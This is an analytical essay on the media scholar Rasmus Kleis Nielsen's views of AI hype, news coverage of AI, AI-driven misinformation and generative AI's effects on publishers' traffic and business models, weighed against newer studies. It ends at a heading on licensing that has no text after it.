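# Rasmus Kleis Nielsen on AI Hype and What AI Does to Journalism

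## Who is Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, and why does he distrust both AI enthusiasm and AI alarm?

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen is a professor in the Department of Communication at the University of Copenhagen. From 2018 to 2024 he directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and he remains a senior research associate there. He studies the changing role of news and media in society, according to his Reuters Institute profile, *Prof. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen*. His books include *Ground Wars*, which won an American Political Science Association award, and the co-written *Avoiding the News* and *The Power of Platforms*.

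A few terms recur in his writing on AI. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Publishers are organisations that produce content, including news, and get most of their income from readers' payments and advertising. Platforms are the technology companies whose search engines, social networks or AI products stand between publishers and the public. Hype means inflated claims about what a technology can do now or soon, which attract attention and money before anyone can check them.

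Nielsen thinks AI is over-hyped in the short term, though he expects its long-run effect on news to be profound. He is about as wary of alarm as of enthusiasm, and for a similar reason. He believes talk about what the technology might one day do crowds out questions about who is making the claims and what powerful people are already doing. He argues mostly from published research on media and politics, so readers can check much of his position by reading the studies.

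### How news coverage feeds the hype

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen writes that many people who build AI complain to him in private that news coverage of it is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. He compared this complaint with research on the coverage and concluded that the opposite is closer to the truth. Industry sources tend to lead the reporting, and reporters often take claims about what AI can do, or might do later, at face value. The Reuters Institute published the article in May 2024, and Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of journalism, republished it as *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024).

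The oldest study Nielsen cites is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet he wrote with Brennen. It analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, announcement or initiative. By Nielsen's account, industry also supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice academia's share. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of the findings, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gives the 33% as a share of articles, not sources. The factsheet's abstract refers to a plurality of sources coming from industry, which fits Nielsen's version better.

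These counts show who sets the agenda, but not whether the articles were favourable, since a reporter can write a scathing piece about a product launch. To judge that, the British team read the articles more closely. They found that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problems they covered, which ranged from cancer to coffee delivery.

The Canadian study is much larger. For *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues collected 7,244 articles on AI from five publications between 2012 and 2021. They used software to sort the articles by theme and count the people and organisations appearing in them, and they interviewed 14 journalists. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages (the English-language files lacked the information for this count). One journalist told them that new technologies get a "wow" treatment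 90% of the time.

The sourcing was narrow too. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) report in their English summary, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, that 344 articles named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep-learning methods behind current AI, nearly 500 times. The most-cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. This partly reflects ordinary newsroom practice. One journalist asked who could talk about AI better than the person making it. But many of those scientists also run companies or hold posts in organisations that exist to promote AI, and reporters seldom mentioned the public money flowing through these networks.

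Nielsen thinks industry is only part of the explanation. He cites *AI anxiety?*, in which Wang, Downey and Yang used topic modelling, a way of grouping texts by the words they share, to study nine newspapers from the UK, China and India between 2011 and 2022. They found both utopian and dystopian stories, and debates that reflected each country's priorities and fears. These findings are good evidence that national politics matters. Nielsen does not use them to argue that the press is mostly positive, for which they would be weak evidence.

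Nielsen bases his account of the overall tone of AI coverage on a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors of 30 published studies. Most of those studies found a steep rise in coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". A factsheet from CAIS, a German research institute, also describes coverage as generally optimistic and focused on benefits. Little of this work covers the period after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a limit Nielsen acknowledges for the country studies. He adds that early research on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between great promise and imminent danger.

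### Killer robots and extinction

That last finding partly supports the technologists' complaint, and Nielsen concedes that some articles do come with a still from a *Terminator* film. He also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about an "AI panic", in which journalists emphasize the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity. He objects that such stories divert attention from present problems, such as discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. He agrees with the technologists that this reporting is poor, but denies that it is typical.

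Dandurand and colleagues make a harsher version of the same argument about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to AI development. They write that coverage of the letter overshadowed documented harms such as worker exploitation and racism. They also regard the letter as partly hype for "responsible AI", which it presented as the good alternative to uncontrollable AI. They argue that what the industry has so far called responsible AI amounts to vague, voluntary principles that nobody can enforce inside a company.

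This part of the case is weaker than the part about sources. Neither Nielsen nor the Canadian team measured whether stories about extinction displace stories about discrimination, and a newspaper can run both. Nielsen calls the claims about existential risk "wild" without arguing that they are false, and newspapers could sensationalise them whether or not they are true. The people involved also don't divide neatly into promoters and alarmists. Bengio, the scientist whom the Canadian team found throughout the optimistic coverage, signed the letter and warned that AI could destabilise democracy.

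### Newer studies of the coverage

Research published since Nielsen's article has challenged the idea that the press is uncritical. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the most detailed test, covering 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. Of these, 100 came from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether benefits or drawbacks dominated and whom the reporter cited.

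Vicsek and colleagues found no hype phase under their strict definition, which requires both grandiose language about AI and a rise in the amount of coverage. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor expressions of disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. The grand promises that did appear usually took up a sentence or two and came from people with a stake in the product.

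The details are kinder to Nielsen than that summary suggests. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Someone currently tied to a company appeared in 155 of the 208, while activists appeared in eight. Tone also went closely with sourcing. Of the 52 articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, 71% leaned towards benefits. Of the 41 that cited no such person, 12% did. (A launch story probably attracts both company voices and good news, so the gap does not prove that the sources produced the tone.)

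The difference between newspapers counts against him. Benefits dominated in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles, while costs dominated in half of the *Post*'s. Without the *Journal*, articles dominated by costs outnumber those dominated by benefits by 50 to 37. Reporters at the *Times* often supplied the criticism themselves, plainly not taking their sources at face value. Of the *Times* articles that cited only invested parties, 38% still stressed costs, compared with 7% at the *Journal*.

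João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their research, describes a mix of fascination with ChatGPT and real unease, including comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons. The coverage repeatedly presents AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as still open. Magalhães says this counters the charge of systematic hype. He still faults the journalists, because he thinks that presenting AI as inevitable serves the large technology companies and that the newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

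Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the periods, outlets and measures studied. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year when coverage in the three American papers had dipped, after a peak in 2019 and before a surge in 2023. Timing is not the full explanation, because the study by Magalhães and Smit extends about ten months past ChatGPT's release. But both newer studies looked only at leading newspapers, and Vicsek and colleagues acknowledge that the *Times* and the *Post* may be more critical than other media. The measures differ most. If an article relies on company sources and leans mildly towards benefits but contains no grandiose language, Nielsen would count it as part of the problem, while Vicsek and colleagues would not count it as hype.

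His claim that industry sources lead the coverage is therefore well supported, and the newer American figures strengthen it. His claim that the tone is generally positive holds for much of the press before 2022, with large exceptions. The phrase "at face value" seems too strong for the best-resourced newspapers. The evidence is mixed for the years since ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies that found more emphasis on risk than before, and another that still found mostly positive coverage.

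### What hype does inside journalism

Another group of scholars has studied how claims about AI affect the people who hear them, leaving aside whether the claims are accurate. This bears on Nielsen's argument because news organisations both report on AI and buy it. In *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) classify the effects by whether they are symbolic, such as status, or material, such as budgets, and by whether they occur inside journalism or in its dealings with the outside world.

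Hype can advance careers in a newsroom, where an editor may gain standing as a visionary by championing AI, or a colleague as a guardian of the craft by rejecting it. It also affects which projects get money. Lewis and colleagues cite research at The Associated Press, the American news agency, which found that staff could win support for a project more easily after labelling it an "AI project" and attaching it to an existing AI initiative. Editors publicise their use of AI to look modern, and they watch what rival organisations adopt. Hype also pushes managers to partner with AI companies, unions to bargain for limits on automation, and journalists to reconsider what their job is.

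None of this requires anyone to believe a false claim. An editor may doubt the promises made about AI and still spend money on it because competitors have. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, similarly describes hype as a system rooted in newsroom norms, labour politics and the technology industry's rhetoric. If this is right, better sourcing, the remedy the coverage studies most naturally suggest, would solve only part of the problem, because a newspaper could print sceptical articles about AI and still reorganise itself around the promises.

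Lewis and colleagues also interpret Magalhães and Smit's work less generously than Magalhães and Smit do. They treat the shared assumption that AI will change society as one way journalists sustain hype, whatever an article's tone. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the assumption is true. Nielsen expects profound change in the long run, so he can hardly object to the assumption itself, only to reporters who adopt it because a company told them so.

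### Politicians and AI misinformation

Nielsen argued against alarm in the *Financial Times* around the start of 2024, ahead of elections in India, Mexico and the United States. In *Forget technology — politicians pose the gravest misinformation threat*, he complained that policy documents dwell on the possible impact of new technologies, while research keeps finding an actual impact from politics. His example was a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which warned of hyper-realistic AI bots and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) but did not mention domestic politicians.

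He then listed what such documents leave out. *The Washington Post* recorded at least 30,573 false or misleading claims by Donald Trump as president before it stopped counting. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that as many as 50 members of parliament, including two prime ministers, had failed to correct false, misleading or unsupported claims in 2022. He also cited the Bush and Blair governments' claims before the Iraq war, and politicians who denied climate change or promoted quack remedies for Covid-19.

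A long list of falsehoods shows how many there are, but Nielsen thinks their influence matters more. In his blog summary, *Misinformation often comes from the top*, he cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, among others, to argue that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. But cues from politicians people already support often do sway them. One false statement from a party leader can therefore have more influence than many from anonymous accounts, which only add to the vast amount of content already online. Politicians can also protect their falsehoods by attacking journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, or by trying to legally prevent platforms from moderating what they post.

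In the same post he objected to the newspaper's headline, which made a claim about priorities sound like a claim that AI does not matter. He wrote that he does not want anyone to "forget" technology and would rather look at root causes: how political elites use technology, and how technology companies respond, sometimes by applying different rules to politicians. His working title was about the elite, though he admitted that it was unworkable. The *Financial Times* article supports his objection. Werdmuller (2024), in a blog post of the same title, quotes a passage in which Nielsen expects AI-generated misinformation, bots and deepfakes in the coming elections and says the key question is how politicians will use these tools.

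Research on the 2024 elections has mostly supported his view. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that fears about AI's effect on the results were overblown. The Reuters Institute published this version of their argument, so it comes from Nielsen's own intellectual circle. For the fears to come true, AI must produce more falsehood than reliable information, people must see the falsehood, and it must persuade them. They argue that the second step is the main limit, because voters have little attention to spare and most rely on a few trusted sources. The people who consume misinformation tend to seek it out, and the internet already offered them plenty.

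On this account, better fakes change less than one might expect. An old photograph with a false caption is often good enough for someone who wants to believe it. A poor smartphone video shared by the BBC will have more effect than a polished one from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. On tailored propaganda, Simon and Altay cite experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its political messages persuaded people, but those tailored to individual readers were not statistically more persuasive than untailored ones.

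Simon and Altay grant that cheaper production helps liars more than newsrooms, since liars have no reputation to lose, and that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates. Their evidence is also dated, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the experiments tested fixed messages, which a reader sees once and cannot question. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already giving it attention, while a stray fake has to compete for it. The results from 2024 are a reason to doubt the predictions made about that year, but a weaker reason for confidence about later elections.

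Some misinformation researchers reject this scepticism. They argue that misinformation, especially deliberate disinformation, demonstrably harms public health, evidence-based policymaking and democratic processes, and that it shouldn't be treated as too rare or too vague to deserve much concern. Nielsen could accept nearly all of this, since his own examples, from Iraq to Covid-19, are cases of such harm. The objection is a bigger problem for Simon and Altay, who rely largely on evidence that few people see false content and that it rarely changes their minds, because falsehoods about a vaccine can do serious damage among a small minority without affecting an election.

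Nielsen's ranking of politicians above technology is harder to test than either side's claims about harm, because politicians increasingly use the technology. If voters follow cues from leaders they support, a leader who uses AI to produce and spread those cues combines the influence that worries Nielsen with the ease of production that worries the cyber security agency. The experiments that Simon and Altay cite compared tailored messages with untailored ones, but answering Nielsen's key question requires comparing a trusted politician who has these tools with one who lacks them.

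## How does he expect AI to change the making of news?

Publishers had lost most of their power over readers and advertisers before generative AI arrived, and Nielsen's expectations for AI in newsrooms rest on that change. He described it most fully in *What's happening to our news?*, a September 2024 talk at the opening of Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin. His parents and grandparents had few sources of information about the world beyond their own lives, so whoever owned a printing press had a lot of power over readers and advertisers. Many newspaper companies made double-digit profit margins as a result. People can now choose from a vast range of media.

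In his account, people spend more time on media than they used to, and often more money, but they choose journalism less. Publishers tend to ask how they can persuade people to pay for news, but he thinks getting people's attention is a more basic problem, because someone who gives the news no attention won't pay for it.

All this is a crisis for journalists and their employers, but Nielsen doubts the public sees it as one. He pointed to the 2024 *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute's annual survey of 47 markets. The vast majority of respondents said all or most of the information they needed was available to them, whether or not they paid for news. He granted that people may not know what they are missing, but publishers can't expect much help from a public that doesn't feel a loss.

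He sorted the industry's responses into two types. "Rearguard" publishers believe that journalism worked well until the world changed around it, while "vanguard" publishers believe the problem is that journalism didn't change too. He did not dismiss the rearguard, which still makes money serving affluent, educated and mostly older readers. But those readers are dying off, and he expects this business to decline at all but a few big winners. He saw more promise in outlets such as Zetland in Denmark, Dennik N in Slovakia and Mediapart in France, and thought the best pioneers began with the people they wanted to serve.

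### How the public, platforms and publishers will use AI

Nielsen had applied similar reasoning to AI a few months earlier, in *How the news ecosystem might look like* (2024). The essay began as a 300-word scenario for AI in Journalism Futures, a project of the philanthropic network Open Society Foundations. The project asked people to imagine what an information ecosystem shaped by AI might look like in 5 to 15 years.

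He starts with demand, which he thinks most discussions of AI neglect. Technology companies and investors have put billions into the metaverse, virtual reality and voice-operated speakers and marketed them as transformative, but these products couldn't transform anything unless enough people wanted them.

He expects generative AI to do better because of what he calls AI pragmatism. People will use AI where they find it useful even if they distrust it, as they already do with search engines and social media. Most will encounter it in products they already use, such as browsers and office software, and may eventually stop noticing it. Publishers who hope that public distrust of AI will protect them are likely to be disappointed, because much of the public is also sceptical of existing news, and seeing rubbish online doesn't necessarily make people value newspapers more.

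On the supply side, he expects platforms and promoters to embrace AI because it offers them an opportunity. Promoters are his term for those who communicate to advance an interest, such as PR firms, marketers, political actors and influencers. He also expects bold trial and error from platforms, new companies and users, which he calls AI experimentalism. Many attempts will fail, but with so many people trying, he thinks some will produce disruptive innovations.

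Nielsen predicts that publishers will mostly be defensive, because AI threatens the business they inherited. He expects them to use AI to cut costs and to get more out of existing material by personalising it or turning it into other formats. He calls this strategy AI incrementalism, but he does not mean that AI's effects will be gradual.

### Why cheaper news may be worth less

His case against incrementalism depends on the idea of commoditised news, which is so similar across outlets that readers see little reason to prefer, or pay for, any one of them. He thinks most news already looks this way to the public.

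Suppose a dozen sites publish similar reports of the same press conference, and AI halves the cost of writing one. The first publisher to use it saves money. Once the others have the same tools, nobody has an advantage, and even more near-identical reports compete for the same readers. Nielsen concludes that publishers who use AI this way will further reduce the value of all but the most distinctive news. He also expects them to fall behind in areas such as entertainment and education, where some competitors will experiment aggressively. Publishers matter less and less for most of the things people want from media, with the partial exception of keeping people up to date.

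He still calls incrementalism reasonable in the short term. Publishers are under financial pressure, and early failures of AI products will make caution look wise. He considers it risky in the long term because savings can't restore demand, and a publisher may become efficient at making something that fewer and fewer people value.

Publishers might spend what they save by using AI on original reporting. That is consistent with Nielsen's argument, since he thinks AI can help journalists do better work. He criticizes publishers that use AI primarily to make the same product for less.

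He sets publishers three challenges:

- Work out what, in the public's eyes, distinguishes them from an abundant supply of other content.
- Consider whether AI is a chance to become more personalised, participatory and personable, given that most news is still one-size-fits-all and one-way.
- Resist using AI as a "faster horse" that produces more of the same at lower cost.

He admits that none of these is new. The second is also slightly at odds with his definition of incrementalism, which includes personalisation. The difference seems to be whether a publisher only repackages its articles for different readers or builds a closer relationship with those readers. In a talk in Copenhagen in May 2026, Nielsen suggested, as a hypothesis, that content may become a commodity but connections with people will not.

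### The bubble forecast

Nielsen wrote in 2024 that generative AI was unlikely, in the short term, to have anything like the impact that the hype suggested. It looked to him "a lot like a bubble, and bubbles eventually burst". The burst would seem to vindicate those who expected incremental change, but only superficially. He expected that, as after the dot-com crash, investment would continue, the technology would improve, more people would use it, and the impact would be profound.

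This view was close to the consensus among participants in the project described in *AI in Journalism Futures* (Caswell and Fang 2024). The project collected 880 short scenarios through an open call, then brought about 60 people, including Nielsen, to a workshop in Italy. Participants broadly agreed that AI would create a fundamentally new information ecosystem within 10 to 15 years, even if a bubble deflated first. Nobody argued that the potential for transformation was overblown, but most struggled to describe the new ecosystem, and many of their scenarios were small variations on the present.

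As of early December 2026, the bubble, if it is one, has not burst. Nielsen noted this year that some analysts expected AI investment to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. In February, Pete Pachal wrote in a *Fast Company* column, *What the 'AI inflection point' means for journalism* (2026), that everyone had forgotten about the bubble and was talking about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A crash could still come, and because Nielsen gave no date, this part of his forecast is hard to refute. Rapid technical progress would not refute it either, since the internet transformed the economy after investors had lost fortunes on it.

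His expectation of little transformation early on is easier to judge. It was too cautious about what AI could do, since AI has advanced far faster than his wording suggests. Within about two and a half years, the leading systems went from mostly answering prompts to working unaided for long stretches, and programming has changed the most. His expectation holds up much better as a forecast of what most publishers would do with AI.

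The order of events also affects his advice. He imagined a slump during which cautious publishers would look sensible, followed by the serious change. Without that slump, they may have less time before the change than the essay implied.

### What newsrooms have done with AI

Early evidence supported the idea that publishers would look for savings first. In *Artificial intelligence in the news*, a 2024 report published by the Columbia Journalism Review, Felix Simon found that efficiency was a central motive for adopting AI and that many of its most beneficial uses were mundane.

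The broadest recent evidence comes from J·Index, a database that Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant and former journalist, began compiling in January 2026. Langer (2026) reports in *What 3,326 documented AI cases reveal about how little AI has changed* that the database covers more than 130 countries and goes back to 2012. Only 35 of its 3,326 cases, about 1%, come from organisations that have reorganised their business around AI. Another 348, about one in ten, involve commercial functions. The rest are editorial tools.

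Those figures fit Nielsen's prediction, but they have several limitations. Gorchinskaya counts a case even if only a single journalist takes up a tool, so one reporter using transcription software counts as much as a company rebuilt around AI. This guarantees a low share of radical change, and including cases from before ChatGPT probably lowers it further. The database also misses many uses of AI. *Who is mapping the news industry?*, a guide from the trade site Journalism.co.uk, described it as a collection of about 3,200 publicly reported cases from 2,000 organisations. That is fewer than two per organisation, and many newsrooms must use more tools than that. Finally, editorial tools aren't always meant to cut costs, since a reporter can use one to search documents that nobody would otherwise have had time to read.

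Gorchinskaya offers less systematic but more direct evidence in *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, a 2025 article for the Reuters Institute. While judging grant competitions, she saw the strategies of about six dozen small and medium-sized outlets. None planned to do anything with AI beyond basic newsroom use.

Business Insider is an example of the behaviour that worries Nielsen. According to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, the American business site laid off a fifth of its staff and later began a pilot in which AI writes quick stories, overseen by human editors, on subjects including politics briefs and the latest Powerball lottery jackpot. The editor-in-chief said extra reporting wouldn't necessarily add much value to these stories. That may be a good reason to automate them, but it also means that any competitor can do the same.

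Some newsrooms have gone much further. In October 2026 the Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* profiled five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use agents to research, write and fact-check stories and to manage the workflow. Five outlets are too few to support broad conclusions about the industry, but they show that the tools now reach every stage of production. Jacopo Ottaviani, a data journalist, likewise writes in *From prompts to loops* (2026) that AI is now part of every stage of his projects and that he feels more like a conductor than a builder.

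*Verdens Gang* (VG), a large Norwegian newspaper, is the most interesting case for Nielsen's theory because it is the kind of established publisher he expected to be cautious. The Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026), an account of the Copenhagen conference where Nielsen spoke in May, describes VG X, a news app that AI manages almost entirely. The app offers summaries instead of articles and updates them around the clock. An algorithm groups VG's articles and videos into stories, and editors request changes by telling the app what they want.

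VG X looks like experimentalism because it drops the article altogether. It also fits Nielsen's description of incrementalism, in which publishers make new versions of what they already have, because it is built from VG's existing journalism. His two categories overlap more than the essay suggests. Whether VG X escapes the problem of commoditised news will depend on whether VG's reporters keep finding things that other outlets don't have.

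VG's experience also weakens his assumption that most individual publishers lacked the resources for the most flamboyant experiments. VG Lab, an internal tool for testing ideas, has two staff and a team of AI agents. Its work led to Norway's fastest-growing app last autumn, according to Gard Steiro, VG's editor-in-chief and chief executive. VG belongs to Schibsted, a big media group, so a small local newspaper might not be able to copy it. But reporters with no coding background at Polaris Media Vest, a Norwegian local news network, have built some of their own tools with AI. A lack of money seems a weaker excuse for incremental change than it was in 2024.

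Publishers' plans are closer to Nielsen's advice than their record is. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), the share of publishers planning to do more original investigation and on-the-ground reporting exceeded the share planning to do less by 91 percentage points. For general news, which many expect chatbots to commoditise, the share planning to do less was 38 points higher than the share planning to do more. Publishers may not carry out these plans, since original reporting costs much more than a story about the lottery.

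If publishers do follow through, they may run into a problem that Nielsen barely discusses. Radically Informed's newsletter essay *Beyond the Artifact* agrees that incrementalism may be necessary for short-term survival but calls it a "death spiral" in the long run. It adds that if publishers all move upmarket to compete for direct relationships with readers, that part of the market will become saturated too. Nielsen would probably accept that being distinctive, though good advice for one publisher, can't rescue all of them, since he expects only some to benefit.

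### A more fundamental break?

Several people who work on AI and news think the change goes deeper than Nielsen suggests, though they agree with him more often than their language implies. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, an essay from March 2026, Shuwei Fang of Harvard's Shorenstein Center warns, much as he did, that publishers who use AI to produce more efficiently may speed up their own commoditisation. She expects the middle of the market, where most publishers sit, to shrink, leaving premium brands at one end and huge low-margin suppliers at the other.

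Nielsen treats generative AI as the latest step in publishers' long loss of control. In his account, they lost control of distribution to the internet and of discovery to platforms. User-generated material then began to challenge their control of content, and AI is intensifying that challenge. Fang thinks it is a mistake to see AI as another platform shift. A platform ranks articles and sends people to them, whereas a chatbot interprets the articles and composes its own answer, perhaps using a sentence or two from an essay of 2,000 words. Reading the article becomes optional, and the AI company learns what the reader wanted to know.

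She is also more hopeful about demand. AI could help people make sense of a municipal budget or a public health study, and could make it affordable to cover subjects that no newsroom can staff today. One of her examples is iTromsø, an Arctic Norwegian newspaper with 25 editorial staff, which used econometrics to examine whether Airbnb rentals drive up housing prices and published the uncertainty along with the results. She imagines such analysis running continuously wherever the question matters, though she admits the product may never exist.

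This is hard to reconcile with the survey Nielsen cited in Berlin, in which most people felt well supplied with information. Both could be right, because people rarely miss something nobody has offered them. Fang's evidence is that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and that nearly a third of conversations were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or personal advice. Only part of that large demand for help is for anything like journalism. She also concedes that established companies rarely capture the growth when an information revolution reshapes their market, so her optimism offers existing publishers less comfort than it first appears to.

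Nikita Roy, a Canadian AI expert who spoke at the Copenhagen summit, disagrees with Nielsen mainly about timing. She told publishers they were in a "Nokia and Kodak moment", judging a new product by the measures of an old one. She argued that AI will change the publisher's role, which the move from print to digital left largely intact. She expects people to send agents to gather news for them, and warned that publishers who wait until agents are reliable will be too late. That leaves little time in which incrementalism is reasonable. Most of the working examples at the summit were newsroom tools or products that publishers offer themselves. Personal agents that read the news for people were still mainly a prediction, so her deadline is uncertain.

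David Caswell, a consultant who has led news product work at the BBC and ran the Open Society project with Fang, borrows Nielsen's vocabulary. After a 2025 journalism festival in Perugia, he wrote *We need to bridge the fault line emerging in debates about AI*, which describes an "AI Vanguard" that accepts AI and wants to shape its use, and an "AI Rearguard" that sees it as an enemy. He puts himself in the Vanguard and asks both camps for better evidence.

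Caswell borrows Nielsen's terms but changes their meaning, so reading Caswell's camps back into Nielsen would misplace some publishers. Nielsen's terms were about whether journalism itself needs to change. A publisher can be keen on AI and still belong to Nielsen's rearguard if it uses AI to defend the old product. A publisher can also be wary of AI without belonging to the rearguard. Nielsen praised Zetland, among other outlets, in Berlin, and Zetland's Lea Korsgaard has since helped launch a manifesto for keeping AI in journalism carefully contained.

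Caswell also writes that attempts to dismiss AI as hype have failed to convince, and that claims about what AI will never do have usually aged badly. Nielsen made no such claims, and he expected the technology to keep improving. But he used the word "hype" about the near term, and Caswell's scepticism about that word looks more justified now than it did in 2025. They disagree more sharply about the role of journalists. In "Machines in the Middle", one of the workshop scenarios that Caswell and Fang describe, AI gathers, assembles and distributes much of the news without a professional class of journalists. Caswell and Fang present this as a possibility to plan for, not a prediction. Nielsen thinks that understanding the world will often require original reporting and someone willing to take responsibility for editorial judgements.

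Richard Tofel, a former president of the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, distrusts confident forecasts. In *On AI Predictions for Journalism, a Plea for Modesty*, he recalls that publishers in the 1990s seized on the slogan "information wants to be free" and, he argues, lost a decade when they could have charged readers. He expects AI to be at least as transformative as the consumer internet, but he thinks nobody yet knows how ordinary people will use it, which AI companies will survive, whether the political backlash will matter or how the courts will rule on copyright.

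His warning applies most directly to Fang and Roy, who describe the new market in some detail. Nielsen was more cautious, telling his Berlin audience that he didn't know what journalism will become and doubted that anyone did. He was much more confident about decline, writing that AI will only accelerate publishers' loss of revenue and relevance. AI pragmatism is also a prediction about ordinary users, a subject Tofel considers unsettled, although Nielsen at least bases it on years of research into how people took up earlier technologies.

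Tofel and Nielsen agree that newsrooms put too much of their AI effort into internal processes, but Nielsen blames the incentives of a business under threat, while Tofel blames a "newsroom Luddism" that he says unions often encourage. Gorchinskaya emphasises leadership, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption* (2026). If Nielsen is right, better managers and more willing staff won't change much until publishers can earn more from a new product than they save by making the old one cheaper.

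## Will AI bring publishers readers or money?

For decades, most publishers let search engines and social networks show their headlines and excerpts for free. In return they got referrals (visits from links on a search engine, social network or chatbot) and made money from the visitors through advertising and subscriptions. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the licensing nonprofit Really Simple Licensing (RSL), calls this an "implied contract" in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*.

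Publishers could never enforce their exchange with technology companies. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), which draws on 34 interviews about relations between the two, notes that Google and Facebook each promised $1 billion for journalism in 2020 and 2021. Facebook began withdrawing from news in 2022, and Google cut its news division in 2023. The exchange was breaking down before chatbots became popular, which fits Nielsen's view that AI worsens problems publishers already had.

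Chatbot answers and AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, remove much of the reason to click through to publishers' sites. In survey research that the Reuters Institute cites, a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never do. People may actually click less than they say. TollBit, a marketplace where publishers sell access to AI firms, found that AI search sends about 96% less click-through traffic than ordinary Google search, though TollBit has a stake in that finding. Mike Reed, chief executive of USA Today Co., said his company has pursued licensing "because we don't see the traffic coming back", according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*.

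### How many readers have publishers lost?

In a blog post of 7 July 2026, *How might the incentives for (news) content to ground AI output*, Nielsen used data from late 2025 on referrals to 2,576 sites that the analytics company Chartbeat tracks. Google sent them about 6 billion referrals and Facebook about 1 billion. ChatGPT sent 4.6 million, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, sent 449,422.

Google sent these sites roughly 1,300 visitors for every one from ChatGPT. If Google's referrals fell by just 1%, the sites would lose about 60 million visits, 13 times the number ChatGPT sent. Chatbot referrals are growing fast, but they would have to grow many times over to matter.

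The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026 that visits from Google search to these sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. The publishers it surveyed expected search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%.

*Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that search referrals have fallen by only 21% since May 2023. If both figures are right, referrals rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, then fell steeply. The American presidential election probably inflated the November 2024 figure, especially in the United States, so the underlying fall may be smaller than a third.

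People reach news sites directly as well as through search. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2026) measured the two kinds of traffic separately for 30 large news publishers. Before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, direct visits fell while search traffic held roughly steady. After that, both fell. In the February 2026 version of the paper, they estimated that total traffic dropped by about 13% after August 2024, relative to 100 large retail sites.

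Direct visits therefore seem to have fallen gradually, and search visits fairly suddenly. The gradual decline in direct visits supports Nielsen's account of publishers slowly losing their hold on the public, since AI Overviews can't explain a decline that began before they existed. ChatGPT could explain some of it, if people started asking a chatbot instead of opening a news site. The drop in search visits fits his account less well, because publishers who had adapted to a slow decline lost a large share of their search visitors in about a year.

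It is still uncertain how much of the fall in search traffic AI has caused. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, and so is the pattern across subjects. Google has largely kept AI Overviews off searches about hard news, and publishers of lifestyle and utility content, such as horoscopes and TV guides, seem to have lost more traffic. But traffic also changes when Google alters how it ranks sites, as it did in August 2024, and when interest in the news rises or falls. Traffic totals for a whole network of sites can't separate these causes.

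Ziff Davis, the American owner of CNET and IGN, lost 37% of its Google referrals, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). People Inc., which owns *People*, Allrecipes and Investopedia, once got about two-thirds of its traffic from Google. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was about 21%, according to *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (Tobitt, 2026). Visits to its main sites fell by 22% that quarter, but revenue tied to those visits fell by only 1% because advertisers paid more for each one. Higher ad rates now seem to be making up for less of the lost traffic. In the third quarter, visits fell by 26% and digital advertising revenue by 8%, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). The company mainly blames AI search and is also trying to get AI companies to pay it.

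### The prediction about licensing

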